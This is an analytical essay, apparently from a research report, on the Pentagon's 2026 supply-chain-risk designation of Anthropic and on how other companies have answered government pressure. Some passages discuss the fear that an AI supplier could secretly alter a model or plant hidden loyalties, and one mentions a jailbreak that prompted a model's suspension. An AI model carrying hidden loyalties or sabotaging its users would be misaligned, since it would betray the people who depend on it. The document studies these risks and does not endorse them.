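American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had also given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks.

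Anthropic's usage policy for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The policy allowed many other uses, including offensive hacking and analysis of foreign intelligence.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this policy once it had delivered a model. It couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter the model or shut it off. If an official had secretly used Claude to watch the president's critics, Anthropic would probably not have found out.

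In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked for a new contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" term in every AI services contract, so every other supplier would face the same demand.

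### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department or any other agency.

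Hegseth also threatened that the department might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was at the meeting, and the government did not dispute it in court. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as too risky to use and the other treated it as essential. Hegseth carried out the threat that treated Claude as a risk, so no court had to decide whether the Act could force a company to remove its restrictions.

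Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months to do so. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

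Amazon and Google, which supplied most of Anthropic's machines at the time, both work for the military. If both had taken Hegseth literally and complied, Anthropic could have lost most of its computing power without any use of physical force.

The agencies moved fast. On the day of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform and the government's personnel office blocked Claude. The following Monday, the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company as soon as possible. Lin's account mentions no agency that openly objected, although there was no evidence that a few, including the Federal Reserve's board, took part.

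This hints at how a national project, whose staff would also be federal employees, might respond to a president. But an order to replace one chatbot with another is much easier to follow than an order to help a faction take power.

### What each side wanted

Amodei told the department that limiting Claude to lawful uses would not resolve Anthropic's objection to surveillance, because AI makes possible forms of it that existing laws were not written to address. The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

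Hegseth and Trump said the dispute was about who commands the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said "unelected tech executives" would not determine the military's destiny. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a national project on much the same principle.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a practical reason. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the break, Amodei had assured the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

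Michael later described much broader restrictions than the two limits in Lin's account. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

Which argument is better depends on who runs the department. A supplier's veto lets a few executives overrule officials who are carrying out an elected government's lawful policy. But if the officials belong to a faction, their promise to act lawfully offers little protection, because they may also control the lawyers who decide what is lawful.

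### Who was willing to supply the Pentagon

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The department and OpenAI said the deal included a "safety layer", but Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Amodei runs a competitor, so his opinion is not neutral evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Hegseth's January instruction is more informative about contract terms in general. A supplier that followed it could still add technical safeguards, but its contract could not forbid any legal form of surveillance.

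The Pentagon therefore still had a frontier model after one company refused, which matters most if a faction needs only one willing supplier. But replacing Claude took time. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain work.

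The government was also much more interested in one Anthropic product than in the rest. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Ten days later, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". A lab seems to have more bargaining power when officials can't easily get the same capability elsewhere, but a faction then also has more reason to capture the lab.

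### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic learned of both designations on 4 March, the day Michael emailed Amodei about a possible new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March the company challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
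|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late 2026 | Lin had set it aside and permanently barred its enforcement | In force while Anthropic sought a rehearing |

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to pause the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

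### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

In August Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Trump and Hegseth had already announced the punishment. He wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign that the department had seen Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

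The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government dropped that claim during the case and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin noted that the department tests each new model before using it, and asked why the department would want to work on Mythos with a company it believed might sabotage its systems.

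She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before cutting it off. She found that a company openly defending its contract terms was not the kind of saboteur Congress meant the statute to cover, and that nothing in the statute let Hegseth order contractors to boycott Anthropic. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that her constitutional and statutory grounds would each have supported the result on their own.

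Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier. At the hearing, she had asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Why the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

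Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas read "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it to refuse certain tasks.

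Katsas then concluded that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. He cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users and a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

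The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. It excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, with the Iran war beginning within days of the break.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. The judges did not split along party lines, since Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican,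 appointed Henderson.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the majority for relying on refusals that Anthropic later resolved. In one incident the government complained of, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov. The firm also asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send unprotected employees into a war zone would now be a supply chain risk.

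The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic couldn't change a model after delivering it, but it could shape how the next one would behave. The department's fear that a supplier could secretly alter a model is reasonable in principle, and anyone worried about hidden loyalties has reason to share it. But that fear applies equally to every supplier, including OpenAI, so it doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

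The ruling could also discourage developers from following Forethought's recommendation to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. If the majority's reading stands, the department could argue that such training manipulates the model, and could exclude the developer on the grounds that the refusals might endanger a military system. It would still have to persuade a court that the national security risk was real, but judges deferred heavily to Hegseth on that point.

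### What is still in force

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business outside defence work. The agencies she named can't enforce Trump's order, though they may still decide, for lawful reasons, to stop using Claude. Contractors can also do business with Anthropic that is unrelated to their defence work, so Amazon and Google can keep renting it computers.

The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. National Law Review advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement and to check for indirect uses of Claude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is less clear whether contractors may use Claude for their own administration, and that the answer would depend on the case. Because this designation was still in force, Michael was correct when he said in early September, after Lin's ruling, that Anthropic was still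 a supply chain risk, as reported in the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. The company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). A week later, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was apparently still pending at the start of December.

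In the California case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review reported in October that nothing further had happened since Lin made her order permanent.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that if the government's measures took full effect, it expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, reducing its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's announcement.

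By then, one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. After the appeals court's ruling, Anthropic claimed that its exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure.

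Anthropic still grew, and the government pointed to the company's rising revenue in the spring as proof that the label had done no damage. Lin gave this little weight because her order had been protecting the company at the time. When Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, it raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon contract. The shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

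The shares had fallen to about $87.63 before trading opened the next morning, when Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. His remarks can't explain the whole fall, because the price had already dropped from its opening $111.50 the day before. The successful share sale also doesn't show that refusing the Pentagon was good for business, because investors may have bought the shares despite the dispute, and nobody knows how much Anthropic would have raised without it.

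### How much one refusal proves

People who think separate labs resist capture can point to Anthropic, which said no to the president and survived. It had its own money, its own lawyers and a chief executive whom Trump couldn't dismiss, so it could refuse more safely than the director of a national project could have. Because it refused publicly, Americans learned what the Pentagon was asking for.

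Rival companies did little to obstruct the government, but some of their employees objected. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Trade associations whose members include many large technology companies also supported Anthropic. A faction would have found it harder to keep its plans secret in an industry where people at competing firms talk to one another and to the courts.

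Sceptics can reply that the government got what it needed. It had another frontier supplier within hours, kept using Claude during a war, and still had a legal sanction in place at the end of the year. Other AI companies also now know that if they refuse a contract term, the government may give them a national security label and a court may uphold it. A government that wanted their cooperation for bad purposes could use the same threat.

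Both replies overstate what a procurement dispute can show about a seizure of power. The department made its demand openly, asked only for lawful uses and did not try to take Anthropic's machines or weights, so this was not an attempted capture. Disputes also reach the courts only when a company refuses, so public cases reveal little about how often companies quietly agree.

The appeals court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's case. A growing company could survive that delay, but it would be far too long if a faction had already copied a model's weights.

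A real attempt at capture might also meet more resistance than the dispute suggests. Officials who promptly deleted Claude from their computers might refuse to use it against an opposition party, and judges who deferred to a defence secretary over a contract might not defer to a president who was trying to stay in office unlawfully. A company that had given way over contract terms might fight much harder if officials tried to take it over.

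## How other companies have responded to government pressure

Anthropic fought the Pentagon in public and survived, but many American companies have given in to government pressure. People who doubt that separate labs protect against capture often cite those companies. How much we can learn about capture from these cases depends on what officials asked for and what the companies had to lose.

Four features make the cases easier to compare. If the demand was lawful, a company that obeyed it might still refuse an unlawful one. If the company had little to lose by refusing, its refusal doesn't show that it could withstand real pressure. If a rival could do the job instead, refusing may not stop the government. And if the demand was secret, the company could agree without having to explain itself to customers and staff.

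### Secret demands for surveillance

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept some of Americans' international calls and emails without a warrant and collect records of who had called whom. The agency needed the phone companies' help because the calls travelled over their cables.

A 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report described the letters that officials sent to the companies. Every letter said that the president had authorised the programme, and all but one said that the attorney general considered it lawful. That one cited the White House counsel, the president's own lawyer, instead. It probably dates from spring 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders refused to approve part of the programme. There is no public sign that any company stopped helping then, even though an important legal check inside the government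 had failed.

USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, a phone company serving mostly western states, had refused from the start to hand over its customers' call records without a court order. Its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, later claimed that the NSA had approached him before the September 11 attacks and denied Qwest a contract when he said no. He made that claim while defending himself against insider-trading charges, of which a jury convicted him in 2007, so whether the refusal hurt Qwest remains unproven. The refusal also protected customers only partly, because when one of them called someone on another network, the other company would have a record of the call too.

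Customers began suing after newspapers exposed the surveillance and a retired AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. In July 2008 Congress ended dozens of these lawsuits by requiring judges to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company being sued had acted on a written assurance like those in the letters. Supporters of the law argued that companies shouldn't have to second-guess the president during an emergency, and that without this protection they might hesitate to help with lawful surveillance.

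An AI company that received a similar letter might now hope for immunity too, but it couldn't count on getting it. The immunity Congress granted in 2008 covered only help that companies gave between September 2001 and January 2007, and the president's opponents might control the next Congress.

A company may also fight in secret, as Yahoo did. In 2007 a new law allowed some surveillance of foreigners without individual warrants, and the government ordered Yahoo to hand over users' messages. Yahoo refused and challenged the order in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets behind closed doors. It lost in April 2008. The government then asked the court to fine Yahoo at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, or about $26 million in the first four weeks and $420 million in the next four. Yahoo complied while it appealed, and lost the appeal in August. The public didn't learn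 which company had brought the case until years later.

In 2015, by contrast, Yahoo's leaders obeyed a secret order to search all incoming email, according to Reuters, and asked engineers to write the software without telling the security team. The security team found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading. If it is accurate, it suggests that a few executives can put a secret government tool into a large company's systems, but may not be able to hide it from the company's own specialists for long.

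### Apple and the locked iPhone

Apple's refusal to help the FBI unlock an iPhone in 2016 is the best-known case of a company resisting government pressure. The phone had been used by one of the two people who killed 14 others in San Bernardino, California. On 16 February a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let investigators make unlimited guesses at the passcode. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter of refusal, and the company asked the judge to cancel the order. Google, Microsoft and Facebook supported Apple in court, although they competed with it.

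The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers might resign rather than write the software. The government asked for a postponement the day before a hearing in March, and a week later it withdrew its request because an outside firm had opened the phone, so the engineers never had to make that choice.

Apple's refusal is encouraging, but the company was in a very strong position. The government had made its demand in open court and threatened none of Apple's contracts, and refusing suited a company that advertised its phones as private. The refusal also didn't keep the phone locked, because the government had another way in. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that some of the FBI's technical units had not looked for one before officials went to court.

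### The law firms that settled and the ones that sued

In early 2025 President Trump began punishing large law firms whose clients, causes or former employees he disliked. A typical order told agencies to suspend the lawyers' security clearances, end contracts involving the firm, make other contractors disclose their business with it and limit its employees' access to federal buildings. Jenner & Block, one of the targeted firms, got more than 40% of its revenue from government contractors, their subcontractors or affiliates, according to *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Several firms told judges that the orders would effectively bankrupt them.

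Nine law firms settled with the Trump administration. Paul Weiss negotiated after Trump issued an order against it, and promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. The other eight, including Skadden, Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, made deals before receiving any order, and most promised at least $100 million. The White House valued the nine deals at nearly $1 billion in total, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. Trump said the firms that settled early had "done nothing wrong".

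The law firms Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. Within a week of Trump signing the executive order against it, each firm had persuaded a judge to block important parts of the order. In May and June 2025, a different judge permanently blocked each order in full. The last of those rulings, *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, notes that every court to consider a challenge to one of these orders had found grave constitutional violations.

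The government appealed. CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reported in March 2026 that the government was dropping the appeal, but it reversed that decision less than a day later. The appeals court heard the case in May. The government's lawyer argued that the lower courts had intruded on the president's authority over matters such as security clearances, according to Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). The judges apparently still hadn't ruled by 19 November, when Simson's *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (2026) reported that the firms' lawyer was discussing what might follow a divided decision.

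Four of the five law firms that received a full executive order sued, so the overall count of nine settlements against four lawsuits is weaker evidence that companies give way than it first appears. (These counts exclude Covington & Burling, which was the target of a narrower memorandum.) The threat of an order seems to have been more effective than an order itself. A firm already under an order could show a judge the damage and had less to lose by suing, whereas a firm that only feared an order could still hope to avoid one by settling. The type of firm probably mattered too. Susman is a trial firm and Jenner concentrates on litigation, so settling without a fight would have hurt their reputations.

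AI companies might respond the same way. If a chief executive agrees to a demand before officials put it in writing, there is no order for a judge to block, and there may be no public record of the demand.

The firms that settled promised the administration a large amount of free legal work, but the settlements did less to leave its opponents without lawyers. Judge Richard Leon thought the order against WilmerHale would deter other firms from taking similar positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *WilmerHale Wins Quick Ruling Against Trump's Executive Order*. Some large firms probably did become more cautious. But Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* found that small firms less afraid of retribution took on many of the cases, and 884 firms joined a brief supporting Susman. Prominent lawyers also left several of the firms that had settled. To face no opposition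 in court, a government has to deter thousands of firms, whereas it can stop seeking free work once it has enough.

Frontier AI offers less of this protection, since a new lab is much harder to start than a small law firm.

### TikTok and ICEBlock

In 2024 Congress banned app stores from carrying TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Companies that broke the ban risked a fine of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, and Apple and Google removed the app the next day.

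Trump took office on 20 January and told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks. They restored it on 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi sent them written assurances. The public first saw letters of this kind in July, after a software engineer requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. In them, the department told the companies that the president could set the ban aside to protect his conduct of foreign affairs, and gave up any claims against them for violating the ban.

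The phone companies had also relied on letters from the executive branch that contradicted a statute, but the Supreme Court had upheld the TikTok statute only weeks earlier. Apple and Google probably needed little persuading, since their customers wanted TikTok and both companies took a share of what people spent in the app. Their caution in January suggests that they cared more about written protection than about the president's approval. A faction that could provide such a letter might therefore get help that it couldn't get just by asking.

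Apple acted faster over ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of immigration agents. On 2 October 2025 Bondi announced that the Justice Department had demanded that day that Apple remove the app, and that Apple had complied. She said the app put agents at risk. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to speed-trap warnings in map apps. He sued in December, arguing that officials had violated his freedom of speech. The Supreme Court had held in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may try to persuade companies to suppress speech but may not coerce them into it.

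Google also removed similar apps, but said the Justice Department had not asked it to. An outsider can't tell whether Google agreed with the policy or saw what had happened to Apple and acted without waiting to be asked.

American iPhone owners normally get apps only through Apple's store, so Apple's removal of ICEBlock was enough to keep new users from installing it. A competing phone maker could not put the app back on iPhones. In AI, a cloud company that hosts several labs might have similar power over them.

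### Payments and shares

On 7 August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, over his past ties to Chinese companies. The two men met on 11 August. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake in return for $8.9 billion that federal programmes had already awarded it but not yet paid, and Tan kept his job.

Intel needed the money, but the deal gave officials little formal control because the government took no board seat and promised to vote with the board on most matters. The deal still shows how quickly a threat to a chief executive can become a bargain over ownership. A company whose founder controls the votes would be less vulnerable to a demand for a resignation, but no less vulnerable to a threat to withhold money.

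The same month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids charging fees for these licences. But the two companies were the best placed to challenge it, and they preferred keeping 85% of the revenue to losing all of it. Like the law firms that settled early, they chose not to sue, and a court can't stop a questionable demand if everyone with a right to sue would rather comply.

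*Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) cites a report that senior officials had held preliminary talks about buying shares in AI companies too. It also describes a rival proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, paid in stock. According to Kalash, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake.

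Kalash thinks companies might welcome a small public stake as "political insurance", because it could cost them less than harsh regulation or an antitrust case. A 5% stake might seem especially cheap to a company that feared Sanders' tax. He would have an independent fund hold the shares, with limited or no voting rights, and would forbid the government to use them to influence a model's output. Without such limits, a stake could draw officials and owners into the same faction.

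A company that made such a bargain might lose foreign customers. Buntz quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who predicts that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company partly owned by its government, much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei. That would worry a company with large foreign sales, but probably not a faction that wanted to use the model at home.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

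Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 because of a government order. It had launched the model in early June 2026 as a version of its more powerful Mythos 5 with extra restrictions on subjects such as hacking. On 12 June it received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled both models for everyone rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

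In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's restrictions. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and complained that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a clear and fair process set out in law.

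*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified the source of the warning as Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic and rents it computers. ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* reported that Amazon's chief executive had spoken to officials including the treasury secretary. Amazon may have been right to raise a security problem, but the episode also suggests that a lab's investors and cloud providers can bring government pressure on the lab, as well as face it themselves.

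The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models were the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lawyers questioned whether those controls could lawfully cover access to a model. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, but it didn't challenge the controls in court. It obeyed, which was safer because deliberately breaking export controls can lead to prison, and negotiated. The government eased some limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

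Officials switched off a frontier model nationwide in a few hours without sending anyone to a data centre. For several days afterwards, the only outside organisations that could use Mythos were ones the government had approved. That month the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. A faction that wanted exclusive access to new models could try to get it in much the same way.

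But the government's stated aim was to prevent hacking, and there is no evidence that anyone used the delay to gain power. Older models remained available, Anthropic published its objections within hours, and the suspension ended after 18 days. The case is good evidence that the government can influence two leading labs at the same time, but much weaker evidence that it could keep their best models for itself.

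### When companies move the government

On 2 June, ten days before the Fable order, the president took a much gentler approach. He signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch, though companies could decline. Trump had planned to sign a nearly identical order with a 90-day review period on 21 May, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Buntz reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had phoned Trump to argue that 90 days would slow American labs in their race with China.

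If those calls changed his mind, three men got the review period cut by two-thirds in less than two weeks. Musk controls SpaceX and Zuckerberg controls Meta, so they could also speak for two of the labs the order would affect. A president who depends on such people for advice, money or technology may find it hard to threaten them.

This influence doesn't necessarily protect the public from capture. A longer review might have helped independent experts find a hidden loyalty before a model reached customers. It might also have given officials three months with every new model before anyone else could use it. A chief executive who can stop an order with a phone call could also offer the president a bargain.

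The White House Accord of 29 September is harder to classify as pressure in either direction. Six companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for safety. Nobody can enforce the promises in court. The companies may have signed to please the president, to avoid stricter rules or because they thought the measures sensible. Anthropic had already called for government power over unsafe models in its June statement, so its signature alone is very weak evidence of how it responds to threats.

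### The cases side by side

| Case | Was the demand lawful? | Cost of refusing | Could a rival replace the refuser? | Was it secret? | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone companies, 2001–07 | Doubtful | Possibly lost contracts | Partly | Yes | Several helped, Qwest refused |
| Yahoo, 2007–08 | Yes, according to two courts | Fines doubling each week | No | Yes | Fought, lost and complied |
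| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Never settled | Low | Yes, an outside firm opened the phone | No | Refused |
| Law firms, 2025 | No, according to four judges, with an appeal pending | Possibly ruin | Yes for free work, no for deterring lawsuits | Orders public, bargaining private | Nine settled, four sued |
| TikTok, 2025 | Doubtful, since officials invited companies to ignore a statute | Unclear | No | At first | Apple and Google restored the app |
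| ICEBlock, 2025 | Disputed | Unclear | No | No | Apple removed the app |
| Intel, 2025 | Untested | Possibly unpaid grants | No | Talks private, deal public | Gave the government 9.9% |
| Nvidia and AMD, 2025 | Doubtful | Sales to China | Partly | Talks private, deal public | Agreed to pay 15% |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Untested | Possible prosecution | No | Letter private, but Anthropic disclosed it | Complied while objecting |
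| GPT-5.6, 2026 | A request, with no known legal order | Unclear | No | No | OpenAI limited the release |

The table leaves out the Accord and the voluntary review order because officials let companies decline both, and nobody has shown what consequences a company would face for declining.

Whether a demand was lawful is a surprisingly poor predictor of whether a company complied. Companies went along with several legally doubtful demands, while Yahoo fought one that the courts upheld. Lawfulness may matter mainly because complying with an unlawful demand is risky for the company, and a letter from the attorney general can reduce that risk even when its legal reasoning is poor.

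Severe threats didn't always produce obedience either. Jenner faced possible ruin and sued within three days, while Apple removed ICEBlock even though officials had announced no penalty. A company that is threatened explicitly, severely and publicly at least has evidence to show a judge. Vague threats are harder to challenge, and a company that does business with the government in many ways can imagine many of them.

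If a company refuses to supply a product or service, officials can often get it from a rival, as the Pentagon did after Anthropic refused its terms. But no rival can comply in place of a company that officials want to stop doing something, such as offering a model or an app, so that company's refusal would directly thwart them.

Secrecy seems to help the government most. The phone companies cooperated for about four years before the public found out, whereas all four law firms that sued over public orders won emergency protection within a week. But publicity didn't protect ICEBlock, and Yahoo resisted without publicity. These patterns are only suggestive, because they come from just ten cases, chosen because they are well known.

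### How far the inference goes

Nobody has a complete list of the improper demands that officials have made of companies. Officials won't advertise their failures, and companies that refuse may stay quiet to avoid more trouble. Suppose officials privately make 100 such demands and companies refuse 70. If the public learns of 15 of the 30 agreements but only five of the 70 refusals, it will think companies give way three times out of four. The public could also underestimate how often companies give way, because a company that refuses and goes to court attracts publicity, while one that quietly agrees may never be found out.

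There are better figures for ordinary requests. Google and Apple regularly publish how often governments ask for users' data and how often the companies hand over at least some of it. In the United States, they do so for most requests. But most of these requests come with a warrant, subpoena or other legal order, so the figures are very weak evidence of how the companies would treat an unlawful demand from the president.

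A company may also cooperate because it already wants to do what the government asks. After the attacks of 2001, phone company executives may have been glad to help. Apple and Google made money from TikTok, and Nvidia wanted to sell to China. If a company would have done the same thing without pressure, its conduct doesn't show that pressure works. The Fable 5 case is better evidence that it does, because Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, although the company had agreed in principle that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release.

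None of these officials asked a company to help them seize power. A cautious board might concede free legal work, a share of revenue or a delayed model to protect the business. Helping a president cancel an election would put the board's members at risk of prison if the attempt failed, and the company's employees might resist much harder. However, a faction wouldn't describe its plan so plainly. It might ask for surveillance of "extremists" one month and a model without safeguards the next, and each request could resemble something the company had already accepted.

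In January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered all three mobile networks to suspend service in some areas. It then used emergency powers to make them send its political messages to their customers, including one advertising a rally supporting him. Vodafone protested that this was unacceptable, but its network still carried the messages. Having three companies did not prevent this, because all of them needed state licences and had staff and equipment in the country. Mubarak resigned on 11 February despite these measures.

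In September 2021, on the first day of Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app that told voters which candidates had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app. The companies resisted for weeks but complied after officials reportedly threatened to prosecute their employees in Russia. Their decision to help an authoritarian government against its opponents makes it harder to assume that an American company would never do the same at home. It doesn't show that one would, because the United States has stronger courts and employees there are safer.

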